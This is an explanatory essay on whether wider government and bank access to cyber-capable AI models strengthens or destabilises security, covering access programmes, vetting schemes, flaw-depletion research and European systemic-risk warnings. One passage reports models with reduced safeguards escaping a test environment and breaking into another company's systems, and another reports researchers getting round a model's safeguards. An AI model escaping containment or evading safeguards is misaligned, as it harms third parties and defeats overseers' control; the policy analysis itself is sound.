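# Does wider government and bank access to cyber-capable AI models strengthen or destabilise digital security?

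## Cyber-capable models and who has been given them

A cyber-capable model is a general AI model that can find mistakes in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had such models. All three withheld the most dangerous functions from the public but offered them to organisations they had vetted: software makers, security firms, some banks and some government bodies. The best known of these restricted-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, opened on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations and grew to about 200 in June.

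Governments and banks outside the programmes have pressed to join, and people disagree about whether admitting them would make everyone safer. Supporters of wider access argue that institutions share most of their software, so a flaw that one of them finds and reports can be fixed for all of them. Critics reply that the programmes concentrate a dangerous ability among a few organisations, make institutions dependent on a few suppliers and create new ways for many institutions to fail at once. Much of this depends on practical details, starting with how attackers use a software flaw to break in.

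### From flaw to fix

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities (software mistakes that an attacker could use) that its model GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. V8 translates those programs into fast machine code and leaves out safety checks that look redundant. In one situation, it left out a necessary check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value became an unexpectedly large number. If the program then used that number as a position in an array (a numbered list held in memory), V8 could treat the position as lying within the list and drop the test that would have caught the error. An attacker who put the right code on a web page could then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. Getting past V8's own inner barrier generally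 takes a second vulnerability, which the model also found.

Until OpenAI reported it, this flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker and has no fix. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the finding and told Google privately, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. By custom, the finder gives the maker a set time, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before making it public. This period is called the disclosure window. Google then wrote a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and gave the flaw a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-15903.

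None of that protects users until they install the new version. A browser that updates itself installs it quickly. A bank may take much longer if it has to test each patch against decades-old payment software and then wait for a night when it can restart its systems. Security staff use "remediation" to mean the whole job of confirming a flaw and writing, testing and installing a patch.

An attacker can step in at any of these stages. Before anyone reports the flaw, an attacker may find it independently and use it against people who have no warning. A leak during the disclosure window has the same effect. The patch itself also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out the flaw and write an exploit (code or a procedure that uses the flaw) against everyone who has yet to update. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory board at the European Central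 Bank (ECB), warned in May that attackers can now reverse-engineer fixes within 30 minutes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AskFuzz. His figure is a warning, not a measurement, and understanding a patch is only part of building a reliable attack. But even an attacker who needed five hours would be faster than a bank that installs patches once a week.

Finding vulnerabilities does limited good by itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states, "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization."

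### Why the same model serves attack and defence

*Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the cyber skill of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's programme, to its general coding ability, so Anthropic did not need to build a dedicated hacking tool. The skills that let a model modify a large program also let it find where the program breaks.

Defenders also need to be able to attack systems. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers testing a server may try to break into it to learn what an attacker could do with a flaw. A working exploit is also the most convincing evidence that a reported flaw is real, which matters to maintainers who have many reports to review and little time.

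Legitimate cyber requests are hard to tell from malicious ones by reading them. One of OpenAI's published test prompts asks for a macOS program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A thief would want this program, but so would a security team hired to find out whether a thief could steal the cookies. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whose computer it is, and neither appears in the text. A developer that blocks such requests for everyone also blocks the security team. With restricted access, developers try to avoid this problem by checking the customer instead of the request.

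### How a restricted-access programme works

OpenAI has published the most detail about its scheme, which it launched as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls Daybreak. Two barriers keep ordinary users from the model's full cyber ability. Classifiers, which are programs outside the model, screen requests and block suspicious ones. The model is also trained to refuse certain tasks. When GPT‑5.5 was current, OpenAI said that approved defenders under the original scheme faced fewer classifier blocks.

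In August 2026 OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as code review and incident response, removed the classifiers around the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version trained further to do specialised attack research and to refuse less. On an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, OpenAI found that GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference for this kind of work because the general model still refused. A bank with Blue access therefore had a very different tool from a penetration-testing firm with Red.

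OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out how corporate customers get access. The organisation submits a form, and an outside firm, Persona, checks that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then decides whether the applicant is eligible and suitable, based on its identity, the intended use, the risks and its ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Even after approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through one controlled account. By default, GPT‑6 Cyber accepts requests through its programming interface only from listed network addresses.

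OpenAI's controls continue after it grants access. The company monitors use, requires legal attestations and, since 1 September, has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to assess, and an ordinary enterprise customer may not pass the model's abilities on to its own clients. Some high-risk requests are still refused.

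The newer the general model, the less Blue tends to unlock. At the end of November 2026 the arrangement was as follows.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | Not available | Open to all Red customers |
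| GPT‑6 Cyber | Not available | Separate approval needed |

OpenAI has admitted more organisations but kept the less restricted versions of its strongest models for a smaller group, so the total number of members does not show how many can use those versions.

Anthropic instead looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. The reasoning is that a fix in widely used software reaches people who never use the model, so a small group of partners can have a large effect. Under this approach, a bank that mostly runs other companies' software is a less obvious candidate than the companies that write it.

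### Access through 2026

OpenAI moved first, announcing its scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, then its most cyber-capable model. The scheme drew far less notice than Anthropic's Glasswing did two months later. Anthropic launched Glasswing with eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and extended access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, which is why some accounts give the starting number as 40 and others as 50. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

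A week later, OpenAI added tiers to its own scheme and put a less restricted model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, in the top tier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic, which judged its model too dangerous for wide release and picked a few dozen users, with OpenAI, which tried to reach as many verified defenders as it could.

The approaches have since moved closer together. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more Glasswing organisations in more than 15 countries, improving the representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. On 9 June it released two versions of one new model, Mythos 5 for restricted users with some safeguards lifted and Fable 5 for general sale with the safeguards in place. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, a weaker model answers it. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT‑6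 Astra. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reports that the model went first to business users in Daybreak, with a more heavily guarded version planned for paying ChatGPT customers.

OpenAI also began offering indirect access in June, when it let security vendors build GPT‑5.5 with relaxed safeguards into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By August the partners included Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, the large accounting firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. Their customers receive findings and help from the partner but not the model itself. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services, as set out in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Google has begun to offer vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without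 cyber guardrails, through a scheme called Fairwind.

The companies describe this as public protection, and it may well be, but they also have a commercial interest in it. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, and reports that OpenAI sees the field as an important way to increase business sales. The companies' statements about how many institutions need access therefore deserve some skepticism.

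The newest specialised model is GPT‑6 Cyber, released on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as finding and validating exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of approved Red customers and said all Red customers would get it over the coming weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI's guide still required separate approval.

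### Which governments and banks got in

Large American banks were the first financial institutions to get access. JPMorganChase was a launch partner. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley began testing Mythos after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank executives together in April to warn them about it.

The CNBC report *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) found that the Federal Reserve itself went without the model for at least three months after that meeting. On 15 July Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other new models, for the Fed and for other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh said. A week later CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had obtained access, and this remains unclear in December.

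Elsewhere in the American government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by April, even though its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. The White House also gained influence over who else could use such models. Cyber Security News relayed reports that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT‑5.6, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. By the summer, the company that owned a model was no longer the only one deciding who could use it, which helps explain Warsh's remark.

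Reports conflict on whether British banks have access to Mythos. According to press accounts in April, Anthropic promised them access within a week, but later accounts described British lenders as shut out. The most specific evidence comes from Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in banking. 中财网's *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), a Chinese financial-news report from mid-July, cites her as saying that only a few institutions in Britain had the model, mainly the British branches of American banks, and that the large domestic lenders had no clear timetable. Anthropic replied that it was gradually opening the model to institutions outside the United States.

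The two sets of reports are compatible if "British banks" in April meant banks operating in Britain, some of which did get the model. If the large domestic lenders were promised access within a week, that promise had plainly not been kept by July. The American government's temporary ban in June on foreign access to Anthropic's models explains only part of the delay. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street had sought an exemption, and the next day *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of one. The ban began about two months after the promise and was over by the start of July, so it doesn't explain why the lenders lacked access in the spring or why they had no timetable in mid-July. It is not established whether they have gained access since then.

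The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, examined earlier versions of Mythos. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Governments evidently have to secure this kind of access again for each version.

Eurozone banks started with less access. The ECB supervises about 111 of the largest, and most European lenders were outside Glasswing in May. National Technology News, citing the Financial Times, reported in *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks* that the ECB planned to encourage American lenders with Mythos to share their findings with European banks without it. CPO Magazine reported that the European Commission and finance ministers had petitioned Anthropic without success, while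 OpenAI offered GPT‑5.5 to dozens of organisations in the EU. Anthropic's June expansion may have included some eurozone banks, but Anthropic did not list finance among the newly represented industries, and there is no firm evidence that eurozone banks as a group have Mythos in December.

Banks without Mythos could still get other cyber-capable models, and their options grew during the year. By December a bank in Frankfurt or Edinburgh could apply to Daybreak, hire one of OpenAI's partners, or buy Fable 5 with its cyber functions restricted. None of these matches Mythos with relaxed safeguards. But in December, unlike in April, a bank that had none of them had probably not tried very hard to get one.

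### Wider than what?

Whether wider access is safer depends on whether the alternative is narrower access, roughly Glasswing as it stood in April, or general release, in which anyone can buy the full cyber functions. The same concern can favour wider access over one alternative but not over the other. Admitting another hundred banks is an improvement on April if the worry is that a few institutions hold too much power, though it still falls well short of general release. For those more worried that access will leak to attackers, each new member adds a risk that the April arrangement did not carry, but the scheme remains far tighter than open sale. A person can consistently want more banks in the programme and want the public kept out.

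Fable 5 is on general sale, but without the cyber functions that made Mythos alarming. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that safe general release of those functions would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools available. At the time, it was giving access to about 200 organisations.

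In any case, narrow access may not remain an option for long. In the same announcement, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, which could be as early as December 2026, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Once such models are freely available, keeping a bank out of the programmes no longer helps to contain the capability and leaves the bank with worse tools than its attackers.

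## The case that wider access strengthens security

Most supporters of wider access expect attackers to get models as capable as Mythos whatever American developers do. The developers, they argue, can therefore choose only who gets such models first. Supporters want the people who repair software and run essential systems to have that head start, and they would include many more of them than Anthropic did in April.

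### Who makes the case

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the aim as "a durable advantage" for defenders, and by June the company hoped for a permanent one. Anthropic reasons that many flaws remain in software for years because few people have the skill to find them. A model that makes flaws easier to find lets software owners fix existing ones before attackers discover them, and check new code before release. If they do both, an attacker who later gets an equally good model will have fewer flaws to find.

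Anthropic has since loosened its own programme. On 6 October it relaunched its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks on cyber requests. Existing Glasswing members move into the level called Specialized Access.

OpenAI favoured wider access from the start, and made its fullest early case in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published in April. The company objected to limiting cyber-capable models to a handful of partners, arguing that criminals will use whatever models they can get and that even middling ones already help them with phishing, reconnaissance and malware. Its alternative, "controlled acceleration", was to admit trusted defenders quickly and require stricter vetting, monitoring and security as models become more powerful. OpenAI also kept the power to cut a customer's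 quota, require a fresh login or withdraw access if the risk rose.

In this plan, OpenAI put the financial sector first among the industries it would prioritise, because sophisticated attackers target it and global stability depends on it. It also promised ways for federal, state and local government to get access. Many small hospitals, water utilities and school districts can't run a cyber-capable model themselves, so OpenAI proposed to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries.

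OpenAI's case had changed somewhat by the autumn. In July its own models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber test, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's October blueprint, still urged governments to get advanced AI to defenders during a brief "defender's window", but it also called on them to impose security requirements on the companies that develop, host and deploy models, and to tackle old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The April plan had relied much more on OpenAI's own vetting.

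Support from people outside the AI companies is stronger evidence, though many of them run or work for security firms that use these models. In June, Washington banned foreign access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter asking the administration to reverse the ban. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by that Sunday evening, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Two days later there were close to 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

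Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let the model write a proof of concept, a short demonstration that a flaw is real. The signatories objected that security teams need such demonstrations to understand and fix flaws, and that other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could also produce them. Stamos added that Fable, unlike Mythos, couldn't turn a proof of concept into a complete attack by itself.

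The letter's two main complaints are in tension. Joshua Saxe, one of the signatories, said in Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but only an incremental advance over models that were already open. If that is right, attackers gained little from Anthropic's models, and defenders who went without them for eighteen days or less also lost little. The letter is more convincing as an objection to the precedent. Security experts told Axios that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders already rely on. If every American developer did this, defenders could not switch to another American model that still had those abilities.

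Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one case. In a letter to the administration, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to rely on a Chinese model during the breach, because American models refused too much of the forensic work. Someone investigating a break-in needs to show the model hostile code and ask what it does, and a model that has only the text to go on may well refuse. A company in the middle of a breach also can't wait for a vetting form to be approved. The senators asked for clearer government rules rather than larger access programmes, but members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had urged the National Cyber Director in May to expand controlled access for trusted defenders.

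### Matching the model to the defender

None of these supporters wants unrestricted access for everyone, so they need a way to decide who gets what. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which slows the spread of a disease without curing anyone. A year earlier, in a report for AI developers, they coined the term "differential access" for arranging access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The report gives developers three approaches, depending on how dangerous the model is.

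| Approach | Model's cyber ability | Who gets it | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Few; the developer may release the model openly |
| Manage Access | Medium risk | Defenders the developer has checked, starting with those who protect others | Identity checks, limits on particular functions, monitoring |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, close to what a state can do | A select few; at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Strict vetting, constant monitoring, perhaps supervised use only |

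The developer then grades each defender on maturity (whether it can use the model securely) and criticality (how much other people depend on that defender). The more powerful the model, the more mature a defender generally has to be. A water company might score high on criticality but low on maturity. If given direct access to a powerful model, it might fail to protect the account or act on the results, so a finished tool that someone else has built and tested would suit it better.

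One scheme in the report goes further by having a trusted operator, such as a government, keep the most dangerous model to itself and use it to stage realistic attacks on other organisations' systems. A bank would learn where it is weak without holding the model. This possibility is missing from much of the public argument about access. Kevin Warsh, for example, wanted the Federal Reserve and other institutions to have the model. Some of them might do nearly as well with a good list of their weaknesses and help fixing them.

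The grading also gives a reason not to admit every bank or government. A large bank with its own team of attack testers scores high on both measures, while a small savings bank or a town council with two IT staff probably scores low on maturity. The same reasoning favours the software makers in Glasswing, and Ee and Kraprayoon point out that their report had proposed a very similar small coalition of "keystone defenders", including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. They had classed it as managed access, although a programme with 50 members worldwide is close to denial by default.

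Ee and Kraprayoon support wider access but think that granting it is easier than helping defenders use it. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about eight months. In that time, someone has to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that a hospital can use without breaking its own systems, and send engineers to install them. They suggest a government programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. IAPS, the institute behind their earlier report, argues similarly in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that many defenders lack the money, staff, incentives or trust to use AI.

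### Why a head start might help

Software makers have two advantages over attackers who use the same model. The maker of a closed program has its source code, the readable version that programmers work on, while an attacker usually has only the compiled version that runs on the machine. The maker can also fix the program for all its users. The first advantage is probably shrinking. Anthropic expected Glasswing partners to use Mythos to test compiled programs without the source, among other tasks, and a model that can do this for a defender can do it for an attacker. Makers of open-source software don't have this advantage, because anyone can read their code. The ability to issue fixes is more durable, because nobody can publish an official fix to the Linux kernel, for example, without its maintainers.

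A repair to shared software can protect everyone who uses it, a consideration that guided Anthropic's choice of partners. Mythos Preview combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have patched these vulnerabilities for every bank and ministry that installs the update. OpenAI cited the same effect in an August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks governments to speed up trusted-access programmes and everyone else to share verified fixes.

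For shared software, though, this argument supports giving access to whoever maintains it. A hundred more banks scanning the same kernel would mostly report the same flaws to the same few maintainers. The case for giving banks and governments access is stronger for systems that only they use. A bank's own payment code, a ministry's badly configured firewall and an old account that still opens the customer database are each specific to one institution, so a patch issued elsewhere won't fix them. OpenAI names excessive permissions and misconfigurations among the weaknesses to fix first. *The Defender’s Window*, by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, also mentions forgotten permissions, and argues that companies that act decisively can make the internet more secure than it has ever been. Someone has to look for these faults inside each institution, and either its own staff or a contractor could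 use a model to do so.

Another argument for wider access is that attackers will get the capability anyway. OpenAI wrote in April that this was almost certain. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that most assessments expect China to have such models within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already. If these estimates are roughly right, withholding models from defenders delays attackers by only months, and only those attackers who would otherwise have obtained access. But restriction affects some attackers more than others. A Chinese intelligence service with its own model loses nothing when Anthropic turns away an applicant, while a small criminal gang might have to wait until someone publishes an open-weight model good enough for its purposes. The case for admitting more defenders is therefore stronger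 when the threat is the intelligence service, because restriction does least to stop it.

### A worked example

An invented example makes it easier to see how these claims fit together. Suppose a widely used program contains N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them. Defenders, searching independently, find a share d, and they fix a share f of what they find before anyone attacks. The number of flaws that attackers can still use is then

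N × a × (1 − d × f)

If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers find 10% of them, they have 100 to use when nobody is defending it. If defenders find 60% of all the flaws and fix 90% of those in time, they remove 54% of the flaws, including 54% of the ones attackers know about, which leaves attackers with 46.

The next table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Situation | a | d | f | Flaws attackers can use |
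|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive search | 10% | 0% | – | 100 |
| Few defenders with access | 10% | 30% | 90% | 73 |
| Many defenders with access | 10% | 60% | 90% | 46 |
| Many defenders, slow repairs | 10% | 60% | 30% | 82 |
| Many defenders, better attackers | 50% | 60% | 90% | 230 |

If repairs are slow, attackers do better against defenders who find twice as many flaws than against a few defenders who repair quickly. The case for wider access therefore depends heavily on how quickly maintainers fix flaws, and a programme that admits members faster than maintainers can handle their reports could easily disappoint its supporters.

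The result in the last row would be worse without any defensive search, because the better attackers would have 500 flaws to use. Repairs remove 270 of these, compared with 54 when attackers were weaker. Each repair made now will matter more once attackers improve, which is the best reason to hurry.

Wider access could also raise the attackers' share, a, if a member's account leaks or an employee misuses it. In the example, moving from few defenders to many stops helping once it raises a from 10% to about 16%. Someone who thinks leaks are likely can therefore accept the whole argument about repairs and still oppose wider access.

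The formula rests on two assumptions that security researchers were debating long before cyber-capable models existed. The first is that the stock of flaws is fixed, so each repair leaves fewer for the next attacker. The second is that defenders are just as likely to find a flaw attackers know about as any other flaw.

### Do flaws run out?

The security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that people searching for vulnerabilities were using up the stock. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), he used a public vulnerability database to measure how quickly people reported new flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If the stock were running down, reports should have slowed as each system aged. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software and looked for the same decline. He found no clear decline either way, even though he tried to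 choose assumptions that favoured flaw-finding.

Rescorla's conclusion challenged the value of looking for flaws. If the stock of flaws is so large that searchers barely reduce it, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw a defender has just found. Publishing a fix then prevents few attacks, while exposing everyone who hasn't installed it. Rescorla acknowledged that his data were rough, so his failure to find a decline doesn't show there was none.

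A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tried to get better data for *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and used its code history to work out when each known flaw had entered. They covered 140 vulnerabilities across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. About 62% had been there since the first version they studied, and reports of these old flaws did become rarer over time, a statistically significant decline.

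That is evidence of depletion, but it was slow. The median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study before anyone reported it. Nearly two in five of the reported flaws were introduced later, in new code, so developers were adding flaws while old ones were being removed. OpenBSD is also close to a best case, because its developers are careful and its code changes relatively little.

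Mythos has since found an OpenBSD flaw that Ozment and Schechter couldn't have counted, because nobody knew about it. The 27-year-old bug, one of the first Anthropic announced, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It dates from about 1999, so it would have been in the code for most of the period they studied. A fall in reported flaws may therefore mean that few remain, or that people have found most of what their methods can find. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

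AI search has in effect enlarged the known stock of flaws. By early June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, which means a lot of repair work and hints that N was larger than most people thought. Whether N now starts to shrink also depends on how many flaws new code adds. Anthropic reports that many partners use the model to check software before release. If this becomes normal, fewer new flaws will replace the old ones, and N could fall faster than it did for OpenBSD, though for now this is a plausible hope rather than an observed result.

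### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Even if the supply of flaws never runs out, wider access could still strengthen security, provided that defenders tend to find the flaws attackers are using. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw, and their results were quite different.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits covering 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities other people had since found and made public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile, and over a 90-day period they found and disclosed less than 1%.

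For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from public records, mostly in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. From these, they estimated that a second person independently reports 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the rate reached about 20% within 90 days.

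Some of the gap comes from who was searching. The people in Herr, Schneier and Morris's records were often hunting for rewards in the same popular programs with similar tools, so they would naturally find the same flaws. The owners of RAND's collection were specialists who had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. RAND could also count only discoveries that became public, so it would have missed another spy agency holding the same flaw in secret. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a bank worried about ordinary criminals, while RAND's is probably better for a foreign ministry worried about intelligence services.

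Both figures are far below the 60% in the worked example. If defenders find 20% of the flaws attackers know about and fix 90% of those in time, attackers keep 82 of every 100. At RAND's 5.7%, they keep about 95. The evidence from before AI search suggests that a year of defensive flaw-finding took rather little away from a determined attacker, so Rescorla's doubts look reasonable.

### Whether AI search changes the rate

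AI probably raises the share of attackers' known flaws that defenders also find. The old rates reflect how few skilled people were searching and how little of the code they could get through, and that share should rise if defenders can now search most of an important program. Supporters of access can also argue that vetted defenders would have the better model. If most attackers use an open-weight model that is some months behind, it will mostly find the easier flaws, many of which the stronger model should have found already. In the worked example, if defenders find 90% of the flaws that attackers know about instead of 60%, attackers are left with 19.

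This reasoning applies less to attackers who have their own ways of finding flaws. An intelligence service may use a private model, employ people who know one type of equipment thoroughly, or search software that no defender has scanned. If defenders catch only 10% of the flaws found in these ways, attackers keep 91 of their 100. More members would help here only if they searched different software or searched it differently, and fifty banks running the same model on the same browser would do neither.

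Nobody seems to have measured a rediscovery rate for AI search yet. The closest evidence is the June letter, whose signatories said several models could reproduce what Amazon had got from Fable. But those models were tested on whether they could spot the fault in code that a person had picked out. Stamos himself told Axios that nobody could hand Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs. Models that find the same fault in a selected passage might still pick out different passages when they search a large program on their own.

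It would be fairly easy to find out by having two developers' models search the same program separately and comparing the lists. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one model finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The second model has found 30% of the first one's flaws. If the searches are independent, its 150 should also be about 30% of all the flaws, which puts the total near 500. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Models with similar training would tend to notice the same flaws, so the true total would probably be higher than this estimate. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, are well placed to try this on their own code.

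## The case that wider access destabilises security

Financial authorities in Europe doubt that banks can act fast enough to use the head start that supporters of wider access are counting on, because a bank has to test and install each software fix without interrupting payments, while an attacker who breaks something loses very little. These authorities don't sell the models, and they would have to manage any resulting crisis.

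The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, makes the fullest version of this case. In June it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector*. On 7 July it issued a formal warning and a report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The ESRB concluded that the new models had caused a structural increase in systemic cyber risk, and that nobody yet had a fully effective way to reduce it.

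A footnote describes Project Glasswing as "effectively halted" by American export controls, but this was out of date on the day of publication because Anthropic had restored access on 1 July. The error does little to weaken the ESRB's argument that European institutions could not count on keeping access to a model that a foreign government could cut off.

### Who gains and who falls behind

The ESRB begins with inequality between countries. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the only prominent one based in the EU is the French company Mistral. A foreign government could therefore withhold the best models from European banks during a dispute, or offer them only a weaker version. The ESRB compares this with existing restrictions on advanced chips and rare earth minerals. It adds that even without an attack, European banks could face higher funding costs and lose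 business to other countries if investors came to think of them as poorly defended.

Attackers also benefit more than defenders. A model can do much of the skilled work in an attack, such as combining several minor flaws into a serious one, adapting an exploit to a particular bank and moving through the bank's network. Defenders can use the same model, but they have less freedom to act on what it finds. Banks must follow formal procedures before they change important systems. They also wait for suppliers to write patches, rely on open-source projects with few maintainers, and run old systems that weren't designed with security in mind. The ESRB accepts that the formal procedures keep systems stable, even though they slow defenders down.

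In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on GPT‑5.5 and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but write in their own name.

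These prices are per attempt, and they include failures, such as a $50 run in which a cheap model gets stuck halfway. Even Mythos took over an entire simulated company network in only some of its attempts. But if it needed ten attempts for each success, a successful attack would still cost at most $100,000, which is little compared with what a gang might steal or extort from a bank.

Aldasoro and colleagues also point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 500 systems, and each has a 0.2% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one system has such a flaw. If the bank halves the chance for every system, that figure falls only to 39%.

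Once inside the network, however, an attacker still has many steps to complete, and each one gives the bank another chance to detect the intrusion. The simulated attack that the ESRB uses to illustrate AI progress has 32 steps. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and by spring 2026 the best could complete all of it. If a bank had even a 5% independent chance of noticing each step, an intruder would get through all 32 unnoticed less than 20% of the time. The attackers' advantage is therefore smaller against a bank that monitors its network well and responds quickly. The ESRB is also concerned about the response, because a bank that waits for staff to investigate gives a fast intruder more time, while one that lets software react automatically may shut down its own services.

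The remaining inequality is between rich and poor institutions. The costs of specialist staff, licences for security tools and dealing with regulators don't shrink in proportion to a bank's size. The ESRB suggests that institutions could extend the industry schemes that already share such costs to cover AI models, which would itself widen access.

### From software flaws to a financial crisis

Banks rank vulnerabilities by how severe they are, how likely attackers are to use them and how much damage they could do, then fix the worst first. This works as long as few flaws are urgent. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the flaws that a public American database scored at nine or more out of ten for severity. They found about seven per day in 2018–21 and ten in 2022–25, but almost twenty per day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks. The count also rises as the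 software industry grows and more people look for flaws, but banks have to deal with the reports whatever caused the increase.

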